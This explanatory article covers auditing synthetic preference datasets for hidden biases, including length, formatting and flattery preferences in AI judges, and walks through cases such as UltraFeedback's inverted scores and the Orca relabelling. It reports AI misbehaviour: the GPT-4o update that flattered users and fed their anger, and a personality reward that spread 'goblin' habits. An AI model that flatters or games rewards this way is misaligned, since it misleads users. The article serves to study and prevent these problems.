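# Auditing synthetic preference datasets for hidden systematic biases

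## What is a synthetic preference dataset, and where can a bias enter it?

A preference dataset is a collection of preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, with the better answer labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Developers use these datasets late in training, once a language model can already follow instructions, to steer it towards the kind of answer people prefer. People originally did the labelling, but in a synthetic preference dataset AI models do it, and they usually write the answers too.

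Synthetic preference data is attractive mainly because it is cheap. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) put the cost of a synthetic pair at one to two cents, against an estimated $1.30 for a pair with a human label. But a single AI judge, a language model that compares or scores answers, often labels the whole set. If the judge consistently favours a feature that the dataset's makers did not mean to reward, such as length, the whole dataset will have a systematic bias, which a model trained on it can learn.

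### One pair, from prompt to label

Banerjee and colleagues' pipeline is convenient to follow because it has few steps and uses only models with openly released weights. They drew a persona at random from the English-language part of Persona Hub, a public collection of character descriptions, and had an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 write an opening message that such a person might send. The same model continued the conversation for up to three turns. For the last turn, it wrote two candidate answers using different random seeds. The model that writes an answer is called its generator. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, was the judge. It read the conversation and ranked the two candidates 32 times in shuffled order, and the majority winner became the chosen answer. They repeated this process to produce 105,005 pairs.

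Other pipelines generate or label answers differently. In some, a judge scores each answer separately and the higher-scoring answer becomes "chosen". UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset whose scores turned out to contain errors, was built this way. Nvidia's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes generating answers with several models. The label came from the known correct solution if the prompt had one, and otherwise from an AI judge or a reward model. The team kept a judged pair only if the judge gave the same verdict twice. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes labeling part of its data without a judge by having a large model write every chosen answer and a much smaller one write every rejected answer.

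### Prompts, answers, labels

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, write the whole process as a product of three probabilities:

Pr(prompt) · Pr(answers | prompt) · Pr(label | answers, prompt)

The vertical bar means "given". They had mostly human-labelled data in mind, but the formula doesn't depend on who labels the data. A bias can enter at any of the three factors.

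The choice of prompts can bias a dataset even if the labels are sensible. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined pairs from the Olmo 3 preference data in which exactly one answer endorsed a premise in the user's message. The endorsing answer won 87.3% of the time when the premise was true and 10.6% of the time when it was false. If a developer collected nine prompts with true premises for every one with a false premise, the endorsing answer would win about 80% of such pairs overall, and "agree with the user" would usually predict the preferred answer. With an even mix, the figure would be about 49%. The English-only personas in Banerjee and colleagues' pipeline are a plainer case of the same risk, since people who would write in other languages may ask for different things.

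A label can only reflect differences between the two answers. If both answers to every prompt are equally formal, no judge's labels can reveal or teach a preference about formality. Movva and colleagues therefore separate measurable preferences (the ways in which the two answers differ) from expressed preferences (the differences that predict the label). They compared two datasets whose annotators had received the same instructions. In one, the answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In the other, a single model, instructed to give answers with diverse values, produced answers that differed in content.

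Generators do more damage when the label depends on who wrote the answer, as in the large-model, small-model shortcut. Every habit that separates the two models then predicts the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give the exact relation for any yes-or-no feature, on the assumption that the two models write independently. If the feature appears in a share p_c of the chosen model's answers and p_r of the rejected model's, a rule that looks at nothing else picks the chosen answer with accuracy

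½ + ½ · |p_c − p_r|

If the large model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the small one in 30%, bullet points alone identify the chosen answer 70% of the time. This rate does not depend on the number of pairs, so a bigger dataset does not dilute the effect. In the paper's own data, which paired a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a 0.6-billion one, the chosen answer was the longer one in about 82% of pairs. In the original dataset, which used many generators and an AI judge, it was longer in 55%. With two pairs of Olmo 2 models, however, the chosen answer was longer slightly less than half the time.

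Finally, bias can enter through the judge. The Olmo 3 team says that AI judges, including the GPT model in their own pipeline, tend to prefer longer answers. They therefore filtered the chat and multi-turn parts of the data so that the two answers differ in length by at most 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

A finished dataset does not record which factor caused a given pattern. If the chosen answers tend to be long, the prompts may have called for detail, the stronger generator may be wordy, or the judge may favor longer answers, and each cause has a different remedy.

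### How a model learns from the pairs

The usual methods of training on preference pairs rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each answer a numerical score r. The probability that answer A beats answer B is then

Pr(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Conversely, if A wins a share p of comparisons, the gap between the scores is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).

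A reward model is a network that learns to score answers. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) gives the standard training objective, which is to minimize −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the dataset. The loss falls as the chosen answer's score, r, rises relative to the rejected one's. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference.

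Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. It uses the language model's own probabilities as the score:

r(answer) = β · log( π(answer) / π_ref(answer) )

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the answer, π_ref is the probability that the reference model assigns to it, and β controls how strongly training keeps π close to π_ref. The loss is the same as before, with this score in place of r. In effect, DPO raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, measuring each against its starting value, π_ref.

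*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) shows that if a share q of the labels favours A over B, the gap DPO learns at its optimum is log(q / (1 − q)), which is again the Bradley–Terry log-odds. Both routes turn the share of labels into a difference in reward, and neither has a term for the reason behind a label.

### Random errors and consistent tilts

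When a long answer and a short answer are equally good, a fair judge picks the long one half the time, so the learned gap between long and short answers is zero. If random errors swap 20% of the judge's labels, the long answer still wins half the time, because the swaps go both ways. Chance moves the observed share by about 5 percentage points in a sample of 100 pairs and by about half a point in a sample of 10,000.

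A judge that makes no slips but slightly prefers longer answers behaves differently. If it picks the longer answer 53% of the time, the gap is log(0.53 / 0.47), or about 0.12, and more pairs only make the estimate of that gap more precise. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) uses these figures to illustrate a hypothesis about human raters under strain. The paper reports no measurements, but the same arithmetic applies to an AI judge.

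Optimization can enlarge even a gap as small as 0.12. At the theoretical optimum, training multiplies the odds of the long answer over the short one by e^(gap/β), which is about 3.3 when β = 0.1. More generally, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, under light optimization, a behaviour becomes more common if it tends to go with higher reward among the answers the starting model already gives.

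Random labeling errors weaken the preference a model learns. If the better answer should win 80% of the time, flipping a random 20% of the labels cuts that to 68% and shrinks the learned gap in log-odds from 1.39 to 0.75. Random errors can't reverse the order of the two answers as long as they affect fewer than half the labels, but a systematic bias can. Suppose a short answer is slightly better than a long one and should win 55% of the time, a gap of 0.20. A bias toward length worth 0.30 changes the gap to −0.10, so the worse answer wins more often.

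Experiments agree with the algebra, at least in direction. Shen and colleagues swapped 30% of the labels at random in four datasets, UltraFeedback among them, and trained reward models on the result. With UltraFeedback the models kept 93 to 95% of their peak accuracy. Their predicted probabilities had drifted towards 50% without reversing. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared random swaps with swaps that depended on length and so created a preference for shorter answers. They trained a small model with DPO on human-labelled data and measured how often it ranked test pairs correctly:

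| Share of labels swapped | Random swaps | Length-dependent swaps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Length-dependent swaps at a rate of 10% did more harm than random swaps at 40%. The values in the right-hand column do not fall steadily, so the exact sizes of the effects deserve little weight.

Averaging only removes errors that are independent of one another. This puts synthetic data at a disadvantage, because its votes can all come from one model, as the 32 votes in Banerjee and colleagues' pipeline did. Shuffling the order guards against a preference for whichever answer comes first, and voting smooths out chance variation, but neither removes a preference for longer answers. On average, 91.9% of the votes on a helpfulness pair matched the majority. Banerjee and colleagues note that this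 consistency does not establish agreement with people, and the judge they checked against human labels was a different model, the one that graded the finished systems. *DeDPO* (2026), a paper on image generation, found that an AI judge matched human choices about 80% of the time and that its disagreements followed patterns.

### Why a correlation is not yet a bias

If an audit finds that answers with lists win more often than answers without them, the judge may be rewarding lists whether or not they help. Or lists may make some answers easier to use, in which case the labels reflect a real difference in quality.

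*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports on a sample of 2,500 pairs from the training data of several reward models. When only one answer in a pair was formatted as a list, annotators picked it 65.5% of the time. To isolate the effect of such features, the researchers built counterfactual pairs, two versions of an answer that differ as far as possible in one feature only. The reward models they tested chose the version with a list in 89.5% of cases, but people mostly chose it too, and the models departed from the human majority in only about 15% of these pairs. AI judges chose the flattering version of an answer 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. This suggests that the preference for flattery is a bias and that the preference for lists is mostly not, but the evidence is thin because people judged only 100 pairs per feature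 and can share an AI judge's bias.

Curci and colleagues propose a test that needs no human votes. They argue that if a task requires a formatting marker, both answers will contain it, so a marker that separates chosen from rejected answers must be spurious. This doesn't seem to follow, because a weaker generator may fail to use the required format, and then the marker is a valid reason to prefer the answer that has it.

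Whether a preference counts as a bias also depends on the dataset's intended use. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users reward informality and jokes while the annotators of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data mark them down, and each preference is reasonable in its own setting. They also point out that a model can learn a feature that didn't cause the preference. If good responses tend to contain lists, training can teach the model to write lists even when annotators chose those responses for their content, so such correlations are worth knowing about even when they have an innocent explanation.

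### What an audit needs

The most useful way to distinguish audits is by what the auditor needs access to. Some require only the data, and the auditor compares lengths, fits a regression, or trains a classifier that sees only style. Curci and colleagues trained such a classifier on answers to school mathematics problems, using formatting features but not length. It scored 83% for one pair of generators and 100% for another, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. Movva and colleagues also work from the finished dataset, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses text as a few features a person can name. Methods like these find regularities with little effort, but cannot by themselves show whether the judge or the generators produced them.

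An auditor can test a judge for bias by rerunning the original model with its original instructions, swapping the order of the answers or submitting counterfactual pairs, and checking whether the verdict changes. This is possible only if a judge assigned the labels, rather than a rule about model size, and if that judge still exists in the same form. Banerjee and colleagues used open-weight models partly because a company can update a proprietary one in the middle of a study.

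An auditor can also run the dataset through the model before it learns from these pairs, and record its probabilities or internal activity. One such score measures how much an instruction describing a behaviour raises the probability of the chosen answer compared with the rejected one. This requires access to the model's internals but far less computing than training.

The most expensive option is a trial training run, which means training a model on the data, or on a sample of it, and testing what it does. When Blank and colleagues had an AI judge check the Olmo 3 data, it found agreement with the user in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones, so the data did not appear to favor agreement. But they then trained a model on the pairs in which a large model wrote the chosen answer and a small model wrote the rejected one. This raised the rate at which the trained model gave up a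 correct answer under pressure from the user from about 12% to 35%. When they reversed the labels and trained again, the rate was 0.6%.

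## What has gone wrong in real AI feedback pipelines?

Four cases are publicly documented in enough detail to trace from the first symptom to the repair. Two involve the open datasets UltraFeedback and Intel's Orca pairs, and two involve rewards that OpenAI used to train the models behind ChatGPT. An AI judge's preferences explain only part of what went wrong, and in one case the known cause was a signal from human users.

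### UltraFeedback: how the worst answers got the top score

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) built its dataset from 63,967 prompts in six public collections. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answered each prompt, and GPT-4 judged every answer in two ways. In one pass, it received all four answers together and rated each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. In another, it received each answer alone and wrote a critique with an overall score out of 10.

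The team knew that AI judges can be biased, so they gave GPT-4 a written standard for each rating and asked it for reasons. They also drew answers from weaker and stronger models of the same family, so that a family's writing style would not always go with good or bad answers. These precautions addressed bias in the judging, but the error seems to have arisen after GPT-4 had rated the answers.

In November 2023 Argilla, a data-annotation company, sorted the answers in the UltraFeedback dataset by overall score and read the ones at the top. Many were useless. GPT-4's critiques of them were highly negative, but their overall score was 10. *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (dvsrepo, 2023), posted on GitHub by one of the company's developers, reported that answers with the lowest score, 1 or less, had ended up with 10, 8.0 or 7.5. Those figures look like 1, 0.8 and 0.75 multiplied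 by ten, and dvsrepo suggested dividing by ten as one possible repair.

To find the other cases, the developers ran a sentiment classifier over the critiques and looked for negative ones with high scores. Across nearly the whole dataset, critiques became more positive as scores rose, with a correlation of 0.35, but among the 9,964 highest-scoring records the correlation was −0.60. About 1,800 answers had a score of 10 and a clearly negative critique. The classifier also made mistakes. It rated one critique 99% positive, probably because it ended with polite advice, even though the critique complained that the answer contained no output. Argilla eventually narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples.

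That is about 3% of the prompts. Random errors at that rate would do little harm, but these were not random, because they turned the worst answers into the preferred ones. One critique quoted on GitHub was about an answer that offered to help with something else instead of doing the task. Training on such pairs weakly pushes a model towards not answering. The dataset therefore had a systematic bias that its judge did not have.

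A quick check would have found the error. If 1,800 of the top 9,964 answers were wrongly scored, a random sample of twenty would have had about a 98% chance of including at least one. Comparing ratings would have worked without anyone reading the answers, because GPT-4 had already given each answer four other ratings, and an answer rated near the bottom on all four cannot deserve a 10.

Argilla reported the bug to UltraFeedback's makers and, without waiting for corrected scores, selected the chosen answers by the average of the four ratings instead. According to Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, this changed the chosen answer in about half the cases. The bug can explain only a small part of that, and the rest comes from GPT-4 giving different verdicts when prompted differently. Two random picks from four answers would differ 75% of the time, so GPT-4's two methods agreed only somewhat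 more often than chance.

The problem may have affected Cui and colleagues' own results. They trained one reward model with the overall scores and another with the averaged ratings, adding the same human-labelled data to both. On three tests of agreement with human choices, the two models scored within a point of each other. On the fourth, the model trained with overall scores was right 62.0% of the time, and the model trained with averaged ratings 65.2%. Cui and colleagues suggest that separate ratings are more precise and that seeing four answers at once keeps the judge's standards steady. The reversed scores could also explain the gap, if the team trained on them before the correction.

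### Test questions in the training data

A second problem with UltraFeedback, which its makers had disclosed, was that its prompts included every question in TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Before release, they searched for 13-word sequences shared with three other test sets and removed 48 matches. They advised users to check the dataset against their own benchmarks.

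UltraFeedback contained questions from TruthfulQA, but the Hugging Face team behind Zephyr and the Allen Institute for AI, which made Tulu 2, both trained chat models on it and then tested them on TruthfulQA. Both models got some of the best scores in their class, as *RLHF progress*, an Interconnects newsletter post by one of Tulu 2's developers, points out. Argilla had already trained its own model, Notus, on the same questions when it learned of the overlap from researchers at the Allen Institute. Argilla added a warning to the published results and promised to remove the questions from later releases. Extending the 13-word search to TruthfulQA would have caught the overlap, and so would reading the paper's list of sources.

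This kind of contamination makes one of the tests for biased labels unreliable, even though it doesn't bias the labels itself. A model that has learned to prefer pleasing falsehoods might still do well on questions it trained on.

Interconnects raises a subtler version of the problem. GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback and also graded the two main chat benchmarks of the time, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, so a model that had learned GPT-4's biases from the data could score higher because of them. This makes it hard to know what Argilla's repair achieved. Notus differed from Zephyr only in its preference data, and it scored 91.4% on AlpacaEval against Zephyr's 90.6%, and 7.30 on MT-Bench against 7.34. Either changing half the chosen answers made almost no difference, or these benchmarks could not detect it.

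### What do the corrected labels reward?

Most developers use UltraFeedback in a binarized form, which reduces all the scores for a prompt to one chosen and one rejected answer. To examine which values this reduction favours, *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) re-scored 500 random pairs with three reward models. Two general-purpose models matched the label in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs. A model trained to assess safety matched it in 45.2%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. The paper interprets the labels as encoding one particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety rather than a universal standard of quality.

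The evidence for this is suggestive at best. With 500 pairs, a scorer unrelated to the labels would usually agree with them between 45.6% and 54.4% of the time, so 45.2% is only just outside the range of chance. The labels look more unrelated to safety than opposed to it. The prompts would also lead one to expect this, because Cui and colleagues did not deliberately include conversations about safety. When two answers summarize the same news article, there is little difference in safety for a scorer to detect. A better test would use only pairs in which one answer is clearly less safe. Either way, a developer should not expect this data to make a model safer. For a different dataset, *Where do LLM values come from* found that the DPO stage made Olmo 3 7B less safe.

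The other two figures, at about 74%, are typical of open datasets, though they imply that a quarter of the labels are doubtful. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored UltraFeedback and three other general-purpose datasets with an independent reward model, which preferred the chosen answer in only 70–80% of pairs. They conclude that wrongly ordered pairs are common. But reward models also make mistakes. The best one that Cui and colleagues trained matched human choices 71% of the time on average, so when a label and a reward model disagree, either could be wrong. Such disagreements are most useful for deciding which pairs to read first, but they can also help with filtering. Djuhera and colleagues used reward scores and ratings of prompt quality to select pairs from five datasets. The resulting mixture was 30% smaller than the best single dataset and gave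 better results on key benchmarks.

### The Orca pairs: a rule in place of a judge

Intel used its Orca dataset of 12,859 pairs to train the chat model *neural-chat-7b-v3-1* (2023). No judge compared the answers. The labels are based on the assumption that an answer from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 is always better. Part of the Olmo 3 data relies on a similar assumption, that a large model outperforms a small one.

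Argilla's *Clean a Preference Dataset with JudgeLMTask and GPT4-turbo* describes step by step how the company used a judge to check the presumed preferences. Argilla shuffled the two answers in each pair, so that the presumed winner would not always come first, and had GPT-4 Turbo rate both. The rejected answer got the higher rating in about 2,000 pairs, and the two answers tied in about 4,000 more. The presumed winner was rated higher in only a little over half the dataset. Intel could have learned this from a small sample, since at those rates 100 random pairs would contain about 16 reversals and 31 ties.

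The count of reversals may be too low, because GPT-4 Turbo is closely related to the models whose answers the rule favoured, and a judge can rate text like its own more highly. Even with shuffling, any single verdict may depend on which answer came first.

Argilla swapped the labels of the reversed pairs. It recommended training without tied pairs, pairs whose better answer scored below 8, and pairs whose question closely resembled one in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. (The code compares against GSM8K's training questions, so a match does not mean that a test question had leaked.) This left 5,922 pairs. Argilla reports that a model trained on them did better than the same model trained on the full original set, but because several things changed at once, the comparison can't show how much the corrected labels contributed. The company also kept the original labels next to the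 new ones, along with the judge's ratings and reasons, so anyone can look up why the judge gave a verdict.

### OpenAI's goblins

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. The company investigated the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem especially worrying at the time.

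Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation broke the numbers down by the personality users had selected. One option, "Nerdy", came with an instruction to be playful and to treat the world as strange. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of other responses.

The instruction alone could not explain why the habit was growing. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave the creature answers higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, where a reward unaffected by creature words would favour them in about half. This figure is a share of datasets, so it does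 not show how large the advantage was. The answers were also not true counterfactual pairs. Those with goblins may have been more playful in general, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. OpenAI does not say whether an AI judge or some other kind of scorer produced the reward.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but mentions of goblins also increased without it, at nearly the same relative pace. OpenAI attributes this to transfer, in which a habit learned in one setting carries over to others. Training on the model's own writing then reinforced the habit. Developers often use answers a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate them. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were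 part of the same habit, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then, and it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor even though it never had a Nerdy option. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction not to talk about goblins and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant (quoted in Willison, 2026), which suppresses the words but doesn't remove the model's tendency to use them.

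The matched comparison that exposed the reward would have worked just as well before training if someone had thought to check for goblins or had compared every word. The company had a more realistic chance to find the cause in November 2025, when it already knew that the word was spreading. If the Nerdy personality was already the main source then, comparing the word's use across personalities would have shown this months earlier.

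### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day.

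OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published soon after the repair, attributes the problem to too much reliance on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the "primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

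Changing the weights alone can make the total reward favor flattery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal subtracts 0.3 for a flattering answer and the thumbs signal adds 0.5. If the weights are 70% and 30%, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.06, but at 60% and 40% it raises the total by 0.02.

Users supplied the thumbs ratings and the results of the trial in which a small group received the new version before launch. Models supplied some of the example answers for an earlier stage of training. OpenAI does not say whether the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, came from an AI judge, a reward model trained on human choices or something else. The one signal it singles out as likely to have amplified sycophancy, the thumbs ratings, came from people. The episode is therefore a poor example of AI feedback failing, but a good reason not to treat human votes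 as a cure. The people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment showed no taste for flattery, but they were presumably reading answers written for someone else, whereas users who click thumbs-up are the ones being flattered.

The tests before launch missed the problem for a related reason. Users in the trial liked the new version, but the new reward also measured whether users liked an answer, so the trial could not reveal the downsides of optimizing for it. The model also did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

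An outside critique, *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, argues that OpenAI failed to test for sycophancy, one of the most likely failures, and then ignored the experts who had noticed it. The first charge seems fair, since such a test is not hard to build. The second is a little strong, because by OpenAI's account the testers were worried about tone and style and had not specifically identified sycophancy. Checking the feedback data might have given them firmer evidence by showing whether answers that agreed with mistaken users got more thumbs-up than answers that corrected them.

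OpenAI has since promised to include sycophancy tests in its launch process, let behaviour problems block a release, and give more weight to expert testers' impressions. As the critique points out, the company did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward.

### Processing errors, judge biases and feedback loops

A useful first test for a dataset with AI labels is to rerun the same judge on the same question. If the new verdict contradicts the stored label, the cause may be a processing error. GPT-4 had already described the faulty UltraFeedback answers as bad, so it would very likely have given them low scores again. With this kind of error, the developer can keep the judge and only has to correct the script and recompute the labels, which is much easier if the dataset includes the judge's original text.

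A biased judge passes that test because it will usually repeat its verdict. Swapping the order of the responses or using counterfactual pairs can expose the bias, and counterfactual pairs would also work on a reward like Nerdy's.

A feedback loop is easier to see by comparing successive models, because a word or habit becomes more common from one to the next. In a single dataset, a few hundred mentions of goblins among many thousands of answers may look like a harmless quirk. The loop can continue even after developers remove the faulty reward, because the answers that reward encouraged may already be in the next model's training data. To find those answers, developers need a record of which model wrote each one and which rewards had shaped that model.

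## How can a bias towards long or formatted answers be separated from a preference for better ones?

Counting how often the longer answer won takes minutes, but the count is weak evidence of a bias towards length. Longer answers are often better because they leave less out, so their win rate depends both on how much the judge favours length and on how often the longer answer is better.

Take 1,000 pairs for which an auditor knows the better answer. In 600 of them the longer answer is better, and the judge picks it 80% of the time. In the other 400 the shorter answer is better, but the judge still picks the longer one 40% of the time. The longer answer wins 64% of all pairs, close to the 60% that a perfect judge would give it. Yet the judge errs twice as often when the shorter answer is better. A judge with the same overall error rate, 28%, but no tilt towards length would pick the longer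 answer only 54.4% of the time:

| | Pairs | Tilted judge picks the longer | Untilted judge picks the longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is better | 600 | 480 (80%) | 432 (72%) |
| Shorter answer is better | 400 | 160 (40%) | 112 (28%) |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 640 (64%) | 544 (54.4%) |

The tilt raises the longer answer's win rate by 9.6 percentage points, more than a comparison with the perfect judge would suggest. Counting how often the longer answer wins can also miss the tilt entirely. If the longer answer were better in only a quarter of pairs, the tilted judge would pick it exactly half the time.

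A more useful measure is the difference in the judge's accuracy between the two groups, here 80% minus 60%, or 20 points. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar measure that uses human choices in place of a known right answer. The gap was about 33 points for GPT-4 and 43 for GPT-3.5. These figures probably overstate how far the judges depart from people, because people also disagree with one another. If two people each picked the longer answer 60% of the time at random, either would show a gap of 20 points when scored against the other. It is therefore fairer to compare a judge's gap with that of a second person scored against the same human choices.

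A test set needs both pairs in which people preferred the longer answer and pairs in which they preferred the shorter one. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a test set made only of pairs in which people rejected an answer at least 1.3 times as long as the other and at least as heavily formatted. A reward model that favours longer answers will do badly on it, but one that always picks the shorter answer would get a perfect score.

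### Regression with a control for quality

Logistic regression extends the idea to datasets in which length and quality vary by degrees. The auditor randomly calls one answer in each pair A and the other B, and fits

log-odds(A wins) = β_L · (length of A − length of B) + β_Q · (quality of A − quality of B)

The coefficient β_L estimates how much extra length helps an answer when two answers are equally good. If a lead in length or quality counts as 1 and a deficit as −1, the tilted judge in the example has β_L = 0.49 and β_Q = 0.90, so it would pick the longer of two equally good answers 62% of the time. The untilted judge has β_L = 0, but if the auditor leaves quality out of the regression, the estimate rises to 0.18 and falsely indicates a length bias.

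The estimate of length bias depends on an accurate measure of quality. If that measure ranks the wrong answer higher in a random 20% of pairs, the untilted judge gets β_L = 0.12, because length partly predicts the quality that the measure missed. An auditor who corrected for this would penalize long answers that deserved to win. A quality measure that favours length has the opposite effect and hides a real bias. Reward models are a convenient source of quality scores, but they may have this problem. Hu, Song and colleagues tested ten of them in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), and all ten gave GPT-4's detailed answers the highest average score and its concise answers the lowest. This could reflect a bias towards length, or the detailed answers may have been better.

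A single β_L also assumes that length matters equally for every prompt. When Saito and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers to three writing prompts, longer answers tended to win on all three, but the relation between length and winning differed by prompt.

Finally, the regression needs pairs in which the shorter answer is better. In the data for *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer answer was also the one built to be better in 99.3% of pairs. Human judges preferred it 66.9% of the time, and no regression on those pairs could show whether they were responding to length or quality.

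A clear length effect may not explain the result an auditor cares about. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that reward models preferred the longer of two moral scenarios, with the log-odds rising by 0.07 to 0.14 for each extra token. Yet their estimated accuracy at equal length was within 0.03 of their actual accuracy, because the right and wrong scenarios were about equally long on average.

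### AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval, the chat benchmark on which Notus and Zephyr scored about the same, now uses a regression of this kind. It collects a model's answers to 805 prompts, and a GPT-4 judge compares each one with a baseline model's answer. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, model the judge's preference between model m and baseline b on prompt x as

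Pr(m wins on x) = σ( θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

The difference θ_m − θ_b is the general advantage of one model over the other. ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The function tanh levels off, so that a large lead in length counts for little more than a moderate one. The last term allows for prompts that are harder for one model than for the other, with γ_x as the prompt's difficulty. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set ΔL to zero and average over all the prompts:

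length-controlled win rate = 100 · average over x of σ( θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

The length-controlled win rate estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Controlling for length made the benchmark much harder to game. By instructing GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or verbose, Dubois and colleagues could move its raw win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with 38 models the improvement fell just short of conventional significance (p = 0.07). This correlation measures agreement with human voters, who may also prefer longer answers.

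The formula assumes that each model gives some long answers and some short ones. As *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out, AlpacaEval does not check this. If a model's answers are nearly always shorter than the baseline's, the regression extrapolates to estimate the model's performance at equal length.

Dubois and colleagues showed that the correction can go too far. They cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left only the strongest intact. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the basic length-controlled rate was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to shortness and then removed that effect. A penalty on large values of φ reduced the figure to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

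An auditor can fit the same model to a preference dataset with the generators in place of m and b. This works best when each generator writes answers of many lengths. In a dataset like Curci and colleagues', where the large model's answer was longer in about 82% of pairs, the estimate would depend heavily on the remaining pairs.

### Comparing answers of similar length

An auditor can avoid the regression by looking only at pairs whose answers are about equally long and checking whether the labels still favour the better answer or the expected generator. This method makes no assumption about the shape of the length effect, but it does assume that the matched pairs resemble the rest. It also discards the prompts on which a good answer has to be much longer than a poor one. Using matched pairs for training, as the Olmo 3 team did with its 100-token limit, therefore removes some valid preferences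 for longer answers along with the bias.

Hu and colleagues matched lengths by generating new baseline answers. They had GPT-4 answer the AlpacaEval prompts in five ranges of length, from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words, and compared each test answer with a baseline answer in the same range. They also asked people to judge both the original and the length-matched pairs. The table shows how often GPT-4's answers won under three different instructions:

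| Instruction to GPT-4 | People, original pairs | AI judge, original pairs | Length-controlled estimate | People, length-matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

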